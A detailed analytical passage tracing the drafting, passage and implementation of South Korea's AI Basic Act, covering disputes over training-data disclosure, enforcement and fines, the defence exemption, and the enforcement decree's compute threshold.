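The dispute over training data lasted longer than the others because a ministry took it up. Developers train generative AI on large collections of text, images and sound, which may include copyrighted works and personal information. An illustrator who suspects that a company has copied her drawings cannot easily prove it if the company keeps the collection secret. The four groups asked the Assembly to make companies publish an outline of their training data and an account of how they dealt with copyright and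 privacy. They argued that without this information, people whose rights had been violated would have no way to respond.

Kim Woo-young's bill would not have achieved this, because it called for reporting to the government rather than publishing. The liability bill that Hwang appears to have reused was strict about users' rights but favoured developers on copyright. Article 14 of the 2023 text, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, let developers copy works for data analysis if they had lawful access.

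The committee's text did not require companies to disclose their training data. On 17 December 2024, when the bill was before the Judiciary Committee, Jeong Hyang-mi, director of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for such a requirement. According to The Asia Business Daily, she wanted to add it to the fourth paragraph of the article on transparency. Her request was narrower than that of the four groups, because companies would have had to disclose only a list of the training data, and only for generative AI connected with creative work.

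Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called the request unacceptable. She argued that a new clause was unnecessary because the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Science minister Yoo Sang-im said that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, standing in for the impeached President Yoon, had settled the matter that morning, and that he understood the culture ministry's opinion had been dealt with. He added that the director did not seem to have followed the proper hierarchy.

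Neither answer addressed whether illustrators and writers needed the list. Kim Hyun's reasoning holds only if another law already requires disclosure, and the culture ministry, which is responsible for copyright, would probably not have asked for a new clause if it thought one did. Yoo's answer shows that the government had overruled the ministry, but the newspaper does not report why.

A better objection was that the Assembly Act limits the Judiciary Committee to checking a bill's system and wording, and a new duty for companies goes well beyond that. The culture ministry should have made its request while the Science Committee was still writing the text. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill that day without the disclosure clause.

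### An independent regulator

The Human Rights Commission and the civil society groups wanted an independent authority to enforce the law. Under the four groups' plan, it would also have provided redress to people harmed by AI. The groups argued that the science ministry had shown neither expertise nor interest in protecting safety and human rights.

The groups also wanted the supervisor to oversee private certifiers. Nearly all the bills let companies have their AI tested and certified voluntarily, with the ministry supporting the scheme. The groups asked the authorities to designate qualified certifiers and keep checking their work, as South Korea already did in information security and data protection. They acknowledged that certification would mean little until the law spelled out what companies had to do.

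Even Hwang did not propose an independent regulator. His 2023 text put the mediation committee under the science ministry, and the minister would have appointed its chair and outside members. A person in dispute with an AI company would have depended on the same ministry that was trying to help such companies grow.

The ministry's reasons for keeping the role are not on record, but some are easy to guess. It employed people who understood the technology, while a new authority would have needed its own staff and budget and would probably have had to fight other ministries over its powers. These were serious practical obstacles for a law that both parties wanted to pass quickly. The conflict of interest remained, however, and the final text made it more important by giving the ministry powers to investigate companies and issue orders, and letting it decide when to use them.

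The question was still open after the Act took effect. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’* reports that AI Civil Action, a coalition of South Korean groups, was focusing mainly on the Act and that AI policy governance was one of its major concerns.

### The civil society bill

Civil society groups had also drafted their own bill. Jinbonet and other digital-rights groups led the work in 2023 and took comments from other activists and experts, as Oh described in his earlier article for APC. The bill was meant to prevent harm from AI and to set up procedures for redress when harm occurred.

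The groups' proposal never formally became a bill. Chang and colleagues say the attempt to introduce it failed, but don't explain why. A bill needs the signatures of ten Assembly members, and the groups may not have found ten. On 3 December 2024, the day President Yoon declared martial law, they instead submitted the text as a legislative petition, which Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced for them.

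The groups evidently knew that the petition came too late to influence the merged text, since Chang and colleagues describe it as a stepping stone towards later amendments. If the same text had been submitted in September with ten signatures, the committee would have had to merge it with the others, set it aside or explain why not. The outcome might have been the same, but the staff would have had to review an independent regulator as a pending proposal, and the groups could have followed what happened to it.

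Oh wrote after the vote that no lawmakers had fought to protect citizens' safety and rights from AI. This is unfair to Kwon and Hwang, who had both tried to write stronger protections into law, and to Kim Nam-geun, who endorsed the petition. It may be more accurate about the final weeks, because neither Kwon nor Hwang is on record as defending his proposals once the merged text existed, and their party, which had a majority, supported that text even though it left the proposals out.

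The 2024 bills of Ahn Cheol-soo, Kwon and Hwang all included a principle of non-discrimination, which was later dropped. On 20 July 2026 the Assembly received a bill that would add anti-discrimination standards and human rights protections to the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections*.

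## Looser proposals that were dropped, and the enforcement powers that were added

The Science Committee also left out proposals that would have made the law less strict. Two of the 2024 bills would have let companies release AI by default, and another would have allowed exemptions from existing rules during trials. Most of the bills had no means of enforcing companies' duties, but the final text lets the science ministry investigate companies, issue orders and impose fines.

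### Permit first, regulate later, again

Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party included the principle in Article 11 of his bill, and Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party in Article 14 of his. The four civil society groups that compared the bills in October "actively" opposed the clause's return, objecting that it had already been dropped during the 21st Assembly after the 2023 dispute.

The policy was older than any of the bills. The government's National AI Strategy of December 2019 had already made it the basic direction for AI regulation, as Sangchul Park (2026) notes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. He adds that the ministry's early effort went into keeping the principle in the law. (He is not a detached observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against following the EU.)

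Sangchul Park dates the clause's removal to the 22nd Assembly, while the four groups date it to the 21st. Both can be right, because the ministry dropped the clause from its own draft after 2023, two members put it back in their own drafts, and the committee then left it out of the merged text. The committee's reason is not on record, but the ministry probably did not press for the clause. According to Sangchul Park, ministry officials have implied informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and accepted regulation to win over civic groups and progressive members. They had little to gain from reopening a dispute over a clause that he describes as declaratory.

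Although the Act omits the "permit first, regulate later" principle, it keeps the first half in practice. A company needs no approval before releasing an AI product, and it checks for itself whether its AI is high-impact. The "regulate later" half is gone, because the duties for high-impact AI apply as soon as a company offers the product, whether or not it has harmed anyone. If the clause stating the principle had stayed, a company could have cited it whenever the ministry read those duties strictly.

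### Exemptions for trials

Article 14 of Cho In-cheol's bill offered regulatory exemptions for AI trials. Such exemptions let companies test products that existing rules would forbid, usually for a limited time and under conditions. For example, a firm in Gwangju's AI cluster might have used one to test a driverless shuttle that did not meet vehicle regulations.

The four groups wanted the article deleted. South Korea's ICT convergence law already provided exemptions for trials of information and communications technology, and the groups doubted that AI needed a second scheme. Nobody is on record explaining which exemptions a company could have obtained under Cho's article but not under the older law. Two schemes might also have let companies choose the one with easier conditions.

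The exemptions do not appear in summaries of the Act. The closest heading in the Ministry of Science and ICT's English text is Article 24, on "demonstration infrastructure". A test site would help the shuttle company, but the company would still need permission under the vehicle rules, which it could seek through the ICT law.

### Duties without penalties

None of the 11 bills in the October comparison set a penalty for companies that neglected their duties over high-risk AI. The bills from Cho, Han Min-soo and Kim Woo-young would have let the science minister recommend that a company comply, but the company could have ignored the recommendation without penalty.

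The four groups considered the power to recommend better than nothing. They also agreed with the other side that the duties might be too vague to justify punishing violations. A bill that required a "user protection plan" without describing its contents would have left companies guessing what they could be punished for. The groups therefore wanted the Assembly to write more specific duties along with the penalties, and to take more time if necessary.

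This was closer to the ministry's position than either side acknowledged. The ministry also thought penalties needed more discussion, but it wanted to pass the law first. The committee followed neither view. It kept the duties almost unchanged and added sanctions, leaving the ministry to supply the missing detail later. It also kept the power to recommend, in Article 34(2), which lets the minister publish details of the measures for high-impact AI and recommend that companies follow them.

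### How Article 40 entered the text

The ministry added the investigation power on 21 November 2024, the day the review subcommittee approved the merged text, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. It told members it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly accepted the clause without much discussion. The five-hour meeting also covered the mobile phone subsidy law and a digital inclusion bill. The committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the head of the broadcaster KBS, and some members' staff had prepared for the subcommittee overnight.

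The newspaper found only one earlier discussion of the AI bills between the parties' members, on 3 September. This may be the first of the two subcommittee meetings that Chang and colleagues count. If so, members discussed the bills before the public hearing and did not discuss them again until the day they approved the merged text.

Deepfakes justify only part of the investigative power in Article 40. A company that offers a face-swapping service without labelling its output is a natural target for an investigation. But individuals make most deepfakes, as Sangchul Park points out, and the Act's duties do not apply to those individuals. Article 40 also covers matters unrelated to deepfakes, such as the risk-management plan of a company whose AI runs part of a power grid.

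He suggests two broader motives for the ministry's conduct on the AI law in general. The ministry grew out of a telecoms regulator that had repeatedly extended its authority to new industries, and it feared public blame if an accident happened and no law punished those responsible. The fear of blame fits the deepfake explanation well, and it would also help explain why a ministry that had wanted to postpone penalties asked for a power to investigate.

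### Which breaches lead to a fine

Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate if it finds or suspects a breach, or if it receives a report or complaint. Its officials can enter a company's premises, examine business records and require the company to submit data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. If they confirm a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won, but only for certain breaches. The table is based on Shin & Kim's breakdown of the two articles.

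| Duty | Article | Covered by Article 40 investigations? | When the ministry can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | 31(1) | No | Directly |
| Label generative output and deepfakes | 31(2) and (3) | Yes | If the company ignores an order |
| Reduce and report the risks of the largest systems | 32(1) and (2) | Yes | If the company ignores an order |
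| Check whether AI is high-impact | 33 | No | No fine |
| Take the required measures for high-impact AI | 34(1) | Yes | If the company ignores an order |
| Try to have effects on basic rights assessed | 35 | No | No fine |
| Appoint a domestic agent (large foreign companies) | 36(1) | No | Directly |

The two breaches that lead directly to a fine, failing to give notice and not having an agent, are simple to prove. Whether a risk-management plan is adequate is a matter of judgment, so it makes sense to let a company correct its plan before fining it. That reasoning doesn't explain why labels are treated differently from notices, since a missing label is just as easy to prove. A chatbot company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI can be fined at once, while a company that releases an unlabelled deepfake can wait for an order before it risks a fine. This is odd, because the ministry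 had justified the law's investigation power by pointing to deepfakes.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing a government inspection among the breaches that can lead to a fine. Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum do not include it. If their shorter list is complete, a company could refuse an inspection without being fined for the refusal itself.

### From complaint to fine

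Suppose a company sells banks a program that scores loan applications, and has never drawn up a risk-management plan. CSET's translation lists loan assessments among the high-impact fields, and a wrong score could seriously affect an applicant's rights, so this example treats the program as high-impact AI. The company has been violating Article 34 since it first offered the program, but the ministry cannot fine it yet.

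A complaint to the ministry could come from a rejected applicant, but applicants have no way of knowing whether the company has a plan. A former employee or a competitor is more likely to know. The ministry then decides whether to investigate, because Article 40 allows but does not require it to.

If it does investigate, officials visit the company and ask for the plan. The breach should be easy to establish, because Article 34 also requires the company to keep documents that prove what it has done. The company could still argue that it complied by taking equivalent measures that the enforcement decree recognises.

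If that argument fails, the minister orders the company to draw up a plan. If the company complies, it pays no fine, even if the program has been scoring applicants for years without a plan. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won ($20,707 at the exchange rate the Future of Privacy Forum used, or about $19,900 at the rate in US International Trade Administration guidance).

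The process is unlikely to run its course soon, because the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

### Was the power missing from the original bills?

On 17 December, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party told the Judiciary Committee that he objected to Article 40. According to The Asia Business Daily's English report, he said that the investigation power was "not present in existing laws" and that adding content missing from "the original text" was undesirable. The second remark shows that he was comparing the alternative bill with the bills it replaced.

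The evidence supports him on the facts. The four groups' comparison of 11 bills mentions no investigation power. The groups were looking for ways to make the duties effective and even welcomed a power to recommend, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a power to enter offices and inspect records. Hwang Hee's bill came closest. It would have let users apply for an order making a company hand over data, which would have helped them in a dispute but was not a general power to inspect companies.

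The comparison does not cover the eight November bills, one of which could have contained such a power. But Asia Economy's account makes this unlikely, because the ministry would not have needed to add the clause on the day if one of the bills the subcommittee was merging already had it.

Park Jun-tae's conclusion is harder to accept in full, because a committee alternative can contain new clauses if they fit the purpose of the original bills. Most of the bills imposed duties on companies, and a power to check whether companies comply serves the same purpose. If committees could never add anything, they could not fix a defect that all the bills shared.

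His point about the procedure was stronger. The public had no chance to comment on Article 40, and the committee's staff could not have covered it in their reports on the original bills. If the government had put the same clause in a bill of its own, the Regulatory Reform Committee would have had to examine it. Sangchul Park writes that ministries often leave legislation to members of the Assembly to avoid such steps. With Article 40, the ministry clearly escaped that scrutiny, whether or not it intended to.

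The objection was also unusual because Park Jun-tae belonged to the ruling party and the clause came from his own government's ministry. The Judiciary Committee approved the text that morning with Article 40 still in it.

### Too heavy for start-ups, too light for large companies

Companies have complained more about investigations than about fines. Days after the subcommittee's vote, an aide to a member of the Science Committee told Asia Economy that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants". That overstates the power, since Article 40 covers only some of the duties and the ministry needs at least a suspicion or a complaint. But the ministry decides for itself whether it has a suspicion, so this requirement is a weak limit.

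Start-ups raised a more specific objection at a meeting with the ministry in spring 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. One representative said that a malicious complaint could force a start-up to divert staff to an investigation, and that this alone could destroy a company with no legal department. The ministry offered to allow exceptions in the decree. Another participant replied that officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked unless the criteria were clear.

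Bae Kyung-hoon, who had argued for minimal standards on LG's behalf at the 2024 hearing, had become science minister by October 2025. He acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. Hwang Jung-a, a Democrat who had sponsored one of the 19 bills, asked him to delay enforcement and to give companies a correction period before fines. The Act already provides a correction period for most duties, because a company that obeys an order to correct a violation is not fined. Hwang's proposal would add one only for the duties to give advance notice and to appoint a domestic agent.

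Civil society groups wanted heavier and more direct sanctions. In October 2024 the four groups wrote that companies would feel no pressure to meet their duties unless the law set penalties. The day after the subcommittee's vote, civic groups criticised the lack of any sanction for banned AI. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, a fine of 30 million won is only 0.003 per cent of turnover, while EU fines can reach 7 per cent.

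The indirect route to a fine further weakens the law against a company of that size. Obeying an order to withdraw a profitable product could cost the company billions of won, but the fine for disobeying is capped at 30 million won. The ministry would have to rely on the company's concern for its reputation and its relations with the government. That may be enough for a domestic company that sells to public bodies, but it constrains a foreign one less.

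The two complaints are compatible because they concern companies of different sizes. A start-up may spend more on answering an investigation than it would pay in fines, while a large company can afford both. Lowering the fine would therefore do little for start-ups and would further weaken the law against large companies. Clear criteria for opening an investigation would help start-ups, and a fine that rises with turnover would put more pressure on large companies. The Act set the same cap on fines for companies of every size and left the criteria to the ministry that had asked for the power to investigate.

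## The Judiciary Committee, the final vote and promulgation

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, a week after the Science Committee approved the merged text, and withdrew it within hours. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him, which suspended his powers, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president. The Judiciary Committee took up the AI bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

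The parties' agreement on the bill held throughout these events. Their policy chiefs had reached it on 13 November, and The Asia Business Daily reported later that month that both parties were promoting the bill, partly because the science and technology sectors wanted it. Oh Byoung-il wrote in an article for APC that they passed it after the impeachment under the banner of "cooperation for people's livelihood". According to Chang and colleagues, the government, both parties and the major media outlets agreed that the AI industry needed more support. Only civil society groups objected, some of them at a press conference outside the Assembly.

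The crisis may have affected the timetable less than one would expect. The bill was already late, because the plenary had been due to vote on it on 28 November, five days before martial law was declared. After the impeachment, both parties had a reason to show that the Assembly could still do ordinary work, and passing a bill they had already agreed on was an easy way to do so.

Their bargaining positions had changed more. The Democrats had needed the ruling party's consent partly because Yoon might veto a bill without it, and he no longer could. They could have tried for a stricter law, but there is no sign that they did. Han had inherited the veto, and any serious rewriting would have taken weeks.

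### The exclusion in Article 4(2)

The Asia Business Daily reported that members of the Judiciary Committee, meeting on the morning of 17 December, wanted the law passed promptly but disagreed about parts of it. Besides the culture ministry's request on training data and Park Jun-tae's objection to the investigation power, they discussed a clause that exempted some AI from the law entirely.

Kang (2025), in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses*, gives a close English version of that clause. The Act exempts an AI system only if it is both "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes" and designated by presidential decree.

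Chang and colleagues write that the committee's text included this clause at the request of the National Intelligence Service, the country's main spy agency. They campaigned against the clause and do not say when the agency made the request or to whom, but the claim is plausible because the agency had an interest in keeping its systems away from the science ministry's inspectors. They describe the clause as new in a text that otherwise differed little from the merged bill of 2023. If the agency did request the clause, it must have done so before the Science Committee voted on 26 November, and so before martial law.

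By 17 December the clause looked much worse than it had three weeks earlier, before the martial law episode. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, told science minister Yoo Sang-im that leaving the definition to a decree meant "broadly excluding everything". He said that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during the "insurrection", as he called it, and asked whether AI could be used in the same way and whether anyone had considered safeguards against this.

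Yoo replied that the AI Basic Act should go ahead as a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate law on defence if necessary. Kim then suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo repeated that matters needing their own law should have one later. As reported, he did not say what would protect lawmakers in the meantime.

### How much could the clause exclude?

Kim's first objection was overstated if the bill already contained the word "solely". A decree can only fill in what the statute leaves open, so the government could exempt only systems used solely for defence or security, not a face-recognition system that the police and the military share. The government still chooses which of the qualifying systems to exempt, however, and the Act sets no test for that choice.

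The Judiciary Committee probably did not add the word "solely" to Article 4(2) that morning, although the newspaper's summary of the clause leaves it out. Kang cites the Assembly's page for the Science Committee's alternative as his source, and the newspaper reports no change to the text. A reporter summarising the clause could easily have dropped the word. Adding it would also have narrowed the exclusion, and such a concession to Kim would have been worth reporting.

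Another small difference between the English versions could matter more. Kang's version exempts AI "developed or used" solely for these purposes, while the Future of Privacy Forum's exempts AI "developed and deployed exclusively" for them. Suppose a contractor builds a system for the army to track enemy agents, and an officer uses it to track members of the Assembly. Under "and", the system arguably loses its exemption, because it no longer serves defence alone. Under "or", the contractor could argue that having developed it for defence is enough. Under either wording, the officer would describe the operation as national security.

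### Would the Act have protected the lawmakers?

Deleting the exclusion in Article 4(2) would have done less for the lawmakers than Kim's question implied, because the Act bans no type of AI. Even without the exclusion, the contractor could still have sold the army a system that predicts where people are from their phone signals.

The duties for high-impact AI probably would not have applied either. In CSET's translation, the biometric item covers faces, fingerprints and other identifying characteristics, and only in criminal investigations and arrests. Phone locations do not fit that item, and military surveillance does not clearly fit any of the other named fields. The army unit running the system could also have argued, like the employer who buys recruitment software, that it was only a user and so outside most of the Act's duties.

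Kim's second suggestion would have achieved more. If the Assembly had made defence a high-impact field and deleted the exclusion, the contractor would have needed a risk-management plan, people to supervise the system, and records of its safety measures. Those records might have helped investigators afterwards, but they would hardly have stopped a commander willing to detain members of parliament, and the science ministry would have been unlikely to confront one.

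The exclusion has a clearer effect on other systems. A company that supplies face recognition to an intelligence agency for use in arrests might otherwise have had duties under Article 34. If a decree exempts its system, those duties do not apply, and people whom the system misidentifies cannot invoke the Act's principle that they should receive an explanation. The police cameras that Oh worries about are not exempt merely because the police run them, since ordinary policing is not defence and, on most readings, is not national security either.

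### Separate laws later

Yoo had a reasonable case for treating defence separately. Inspections by science ministry officials and advance notices to users do not suit a classified weapons programme. Kang notes that the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. (The EU had a further reason for its exemption, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. South Korea's Assembly can legislate on both.)

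But the need for special rules does not explain why the general law should not apply in the meantime. Chang and colleagues propose that the Act cover defence and security AI, with the Assembly able to pass special laws where necessary. Military systems would then have had some rules from the start, and the military and the intelligence service would have had a reason to ask for a special law soon. Under Article 4(2), they have no such reason, because the exempted systems are free of the Act's duties until the Assembly passes one.

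The bill already deferred to other laws, in the clause that Kim Hyun cited against the culture ministry's request. If that clause could accommodate copyright law, it could presumably have accommodated a future law on military AI, so the exclusion was not needed to give such a law priority. Its main effect was to exempt the designated systems before anyone had written a law to govern them.

Chang and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that it was uncertain when separate laws would come, and it is unclear whether the Assembly has passed one since. They called the exclusion "toxic", citing the intelligence service's history of human rights violations and political interference and the military's part in martial law. Although both institutions had recently given the Assembly grounds for caution, the Judiciary Committee approved the bill the same morning. The committee's remit was limited to the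 bill's system and wording. It could properly have asked whether the delegation to a decree was too vague, but the Science Committee was responsible for deciding whether the law should cover the army.

### The vote of 26 December

The plenary voted on a Thursday afternoon, nine days after the Judiciary Committee did. Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reports 260 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions, with 264 members of the 300-seat Assembly present.

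Press reports of the vote do not identify the four members who withheld their support, and no reasons for their votes are on record, so the votes are not evidence of support for the civil society groups. A member could have opposed the bill because it regulated too little or too much, or because of a single clause such as the investigation power. Four votes are too few to suggest that a party or an organised group opposed it.

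The near-unanimous vote is also weak evidence that members were satisfied with the details. Kim Yong-min and Park Jun-tae, from opposing parties, had raised serious objections to different clauses nine days earlier. The newspaper mentions no amendment in the plenary, so members could apparently only accept or reject the whole text. Anyone who wanted an AI law but disliked Article 4(2) had good reason to vote for the bill.

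At the same sitting, members passed an amendment to the Elementary and Secondary Education Act that classed AI digital textbooks as educational materials instead of official textbooks. Schools would not have to adopt them, and principals would decide whether to use them. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, left pupil-assessment systems on the market and imposed duties on the companies behind them. The Assembly was evidently willing to restrict a particular use of AI when that use had itself become controversial.

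Other economic bills did not reach the plenary that day in December 2024, including an amendment to raise the deposit protection limit from 50 million to 100 million won.

In the Ministry of Science and ICT's release, Yoo said the law would reduce uncertainty for companies, encourage large public and private investment, and help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers. He called the Act's passage a beginning rather than an end, a remark also reported in Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*, and promised to move quickly on the Act's implementing rules and on a national AI computing centre. He was only partly right about uncertainty at that point, because companies now knew there would be duties, but several of the limits that decided which companies had them did not yet exist.

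### Transfer and promulgation

The Assembly impeached acting president Han on 27 December, the day after the AI vote, and the deputy prime minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over as acting president. As of 30 December, the Assembly had not yet sent the bill to the government, according to Shin & Kim. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, dates the transfer to 10 January 2025. Choi then had the usual 15 days to decide on the bill.

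Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, saw no reason for a veto. He said vetoes were unusual, which is a weak argument given that Yoon had used several as president. His much stronger argument was that every party supported the bill. The Assembly can override a veto with two-thirds of the members present, or 176 votes if 264 attend, and this bill had won 260. A veto would have set an unelected acting president against almost the whole Assembly over a law that his own government wanted.

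The science ministry had said in December that the State Council, the cabinet, would decide on the bill early in the new year, so the decision must have come between the transfer on 10 January and the promulgation on 21 January. Police arrested Yoon on 15 January, but the bill was still promulgated four days before its deadline. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists it as Act No. 20676.

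The OECD's entry dates the final vote to December 2024, and the government promulgated the Act in January 2025. Some web pages date the committee and plenary votes to April and June 2025, which cannot be right because the Act had already been promulgated.

### Why the law waited a year

Andrews notes that South Korean laws typically take effect 20 days after promulgation. On that schedule, the AI Basic Act would have applied from about 10 February 2025. The Act instead set its start date one year after promulgation, on 22 January 2026.

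The ministry called the year a grace period, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as time for companies to prepare and for the government to issue decrees and guidelines. The government had to act before companies could prepare for some of the most important duties. In February 2025, a company training a large model could not have known whether it had to assess and report risks under Article 32, because no decree had set the computing threshold. A foreign company could not have known whether it needed an agent in South Korea, because the user and revenue thresholds were also missing. Companies also lacked detailed criteria for deciding whether their AI was high-impact.

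If the law had applied after 20 days, the duty to tell users about generative AI, and the fines for breaking it, would have taken effect while some of the heavier duties still had no clear scope. The Assembly could have avoided this by phasing in the Act, as the EU did with its AI Act, whose bans applied before most of its other rules. But the Korean Act had no bans to bring forward, and a single start date was easier for companies to follow.

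The delay had fairly little effect on the promotional side of the law, because the government already had a national AI committee and could fund AI projects under existing laws. It affected people with complaints about high-impact AI more, since they could not ask the ministry to investigate under the Act until January 2026.

Companies also had less than the full year to prepare for the detailed rules. Min advised them to use the year to prepare for risk management, notices, explanations and labels, but added that much would depend on the coming decrees. A company that drafted a risk-management plan in early 2025 might have to rewrite it when the detailed standards appeared. The ministry planned to have the decree and guidelines under way early in 2025, and each month it took to finish them left companies a month less to prepare for the final rules.

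## How the enforcement decree was written

The Act left the enforcement decree to set the computing threshold in Article 32, the criteria for high-impact AI, the form of labels on AI output, and the size at which a foreign company must appoint a domestic representative under Article 36. The decree could also add fields to the high-impact list. The science ministry had to decide when to start fining companies.

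### From the first draft to the final decree

The ministry announced on 15 January 2025 that it was drafting the decree, six days before the Act's promulgation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree* (2025). The software trade association BSA (2025) sent its first comments in March, before a draft was available. The ministry planned to publish one by the end of June but missed that date, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview from a US think tank. South Korea had elected a new president, Lee Jae Myung, in early June, and the change of government probably delayed the ministry.

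The ministry presented the first draft, with 34 provisions, to Lee's new National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. Its stated aim was "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. On 17 September the ministry added drafts of two ministerial notices and five guidelines, which were to supply detail that the decree left out. CCIA (2025), a US trade association for technology companies, put the guidelines at about 400 pages.

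The ministry then revised the draft and opened a formal comment period of 40 days on 12 November, as The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported. The press release of that day, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names five other bodies that the ministry consulted:

- the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety
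- the Financial Services Commission
- the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission
- the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy
- the Personal Information Protection Commission

The draft shows that they and the science ministry had to settle how to handle overlapping duties, though no disagreement between them is on record. A company that makes AI medical software already had duties under the Digital Medical Products Act, and the AI Basic Act could have made it repeat much of the same work. The draft therefore treated a company that had taken equivalent measures under another law as having met its duties under the AI Basic Act.

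Comments on the draft decree closed on 22 December. The State Council must have approved the decree in the following month, because the president signed Presidential Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026). The decree took effect with the Act the next day, except for some entries on digital medical devices, which followed on 24 January. BSA had complained in December that companies would have less than a month to adapt to the final rules. In the event, the president signed them one day before the duties began. (The government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, following the Act's first amendment, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).)

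The table compares the three versions on the points the Act left open. The September column relies mainly on CCIA's comments, which cover the draft only up to Article 27, just before the test for foreign companies. The column for the final rules relies on a February 2026 summary by Shin & Kim and on the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guidance for exporters.

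| Open point | September 2025 | November 2025 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for the largest systems | 10²⁶ training operations, with further criteria in a notice | The same | 10²⁶ operations, cutting-edge technology, and likely broad and serious effects on basic rights |
| Deciding what is high-impact | Minister weighs field of use and the severity and frequency of risk; 30 days, extendable by 30 | The same factors and time limits; written reasons for an extension | Company checks first and may ask the minister to confirm |
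| Labels on AI output | Readable by people or by machines | The same, but a machine-readable label needs at least one notice that people can perceive | Readable by people or by machines; for deepfakes, clear to users |
| Foreign companies that need a representative | – | Annual revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, a million daily Korean users, or a request for data after an incident | The same three size tests, or a fine for ignoring an order |
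| Fines | A guidance period of unstated length | No fines for at least a year | No fines and few investigations for at least a year |

Article numbers from the labelling rule onwards are one higher in the final decree than in the drafts. The labelling rule, which the commenters call Article 22, is now Article 23, and the compute threshold moved from Article 23 to Article 24.

Article 2 of the November draft also specified which defence and security work the Act excludes. Kim Yong-min had feared in the Judiciary Committee that a decree could exclude "everything". The ministry's release described the exclusion as the Act does, limiting it to AI used solely for those purposes.

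### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The threshold is a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications used to train a model. The Act refers to cumulative computation, so it doesn't matter whether a developer performs them over one month or six. The Stimson Center and BSA (2025), in its comments of 22 December, both describe the threshold as a number of operations per second, but that would measure a computer's speed.

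Developers usually estimate the total as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The factor of six consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

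6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 60 per cent of the threshold, so the developer would have no duty under Article 32. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would need to train a model of that size on about 33 trillion tokens. The same model would be well above the EU's corresponding threshold of 10²⁵.

The ministry justified its figure by citing technological progress and rules abroad, including the "U.S." standard and California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, confirm that California's threshold is 10²⁶. They judge, from published estimates, that neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model above it by 30 July 2026. By following California rather than the EU, the ministry spared all but the largest developers.

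CCIA still objected, although it called the safety duties undemanding and in line with what companies already do voluntarily. It argued that compute is a poor measure of risk and is getting worse, because developers keep getting more capability out of less computing. It gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to ones the decree would cover. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the decree's threshold and also below the EU's, which supports CCIA's argument.

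The decree could not drop the compute threshold altogether, as CCIA and BSA wanted, because Article 32 itself defines the systems it covers by their training compute and leaves only the number to the decree. It also could not apply the threshold to models instead of systems, as they asked, because the word "system" is in the statute and only the Assembly could change it. BSA explained that one language model can be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps, chatbots and coding tools, and CCIA had the sensible concern that companies would have to assess the same model again for each of them.

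CCIA also warned that the threshold would mainly affect US companies while sparing their Korean and Chinese competitors, which might conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. This objection is less convincing, since California applies the same threshold to companies on its own territory.

The industry did better with the two additional conditions. The September draft notice limited the duty to systems that use the most advanced AI technology of the day and that risk a broad and serious effect on life, safety or basic rights. CCIA wanted all three criteria in the decree itself, to make them binding and certain. Shin & Kim's account of the final rules lists all three and cites Article 24 of the decree, so the ministry appears to have agreed. A developer above 10²⁶ can now argue that newer models have overtaken its own, or that its system is too specialised to affect many people. As a result,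 developers can no longer tell from training compute alone whether Article 32 applies.

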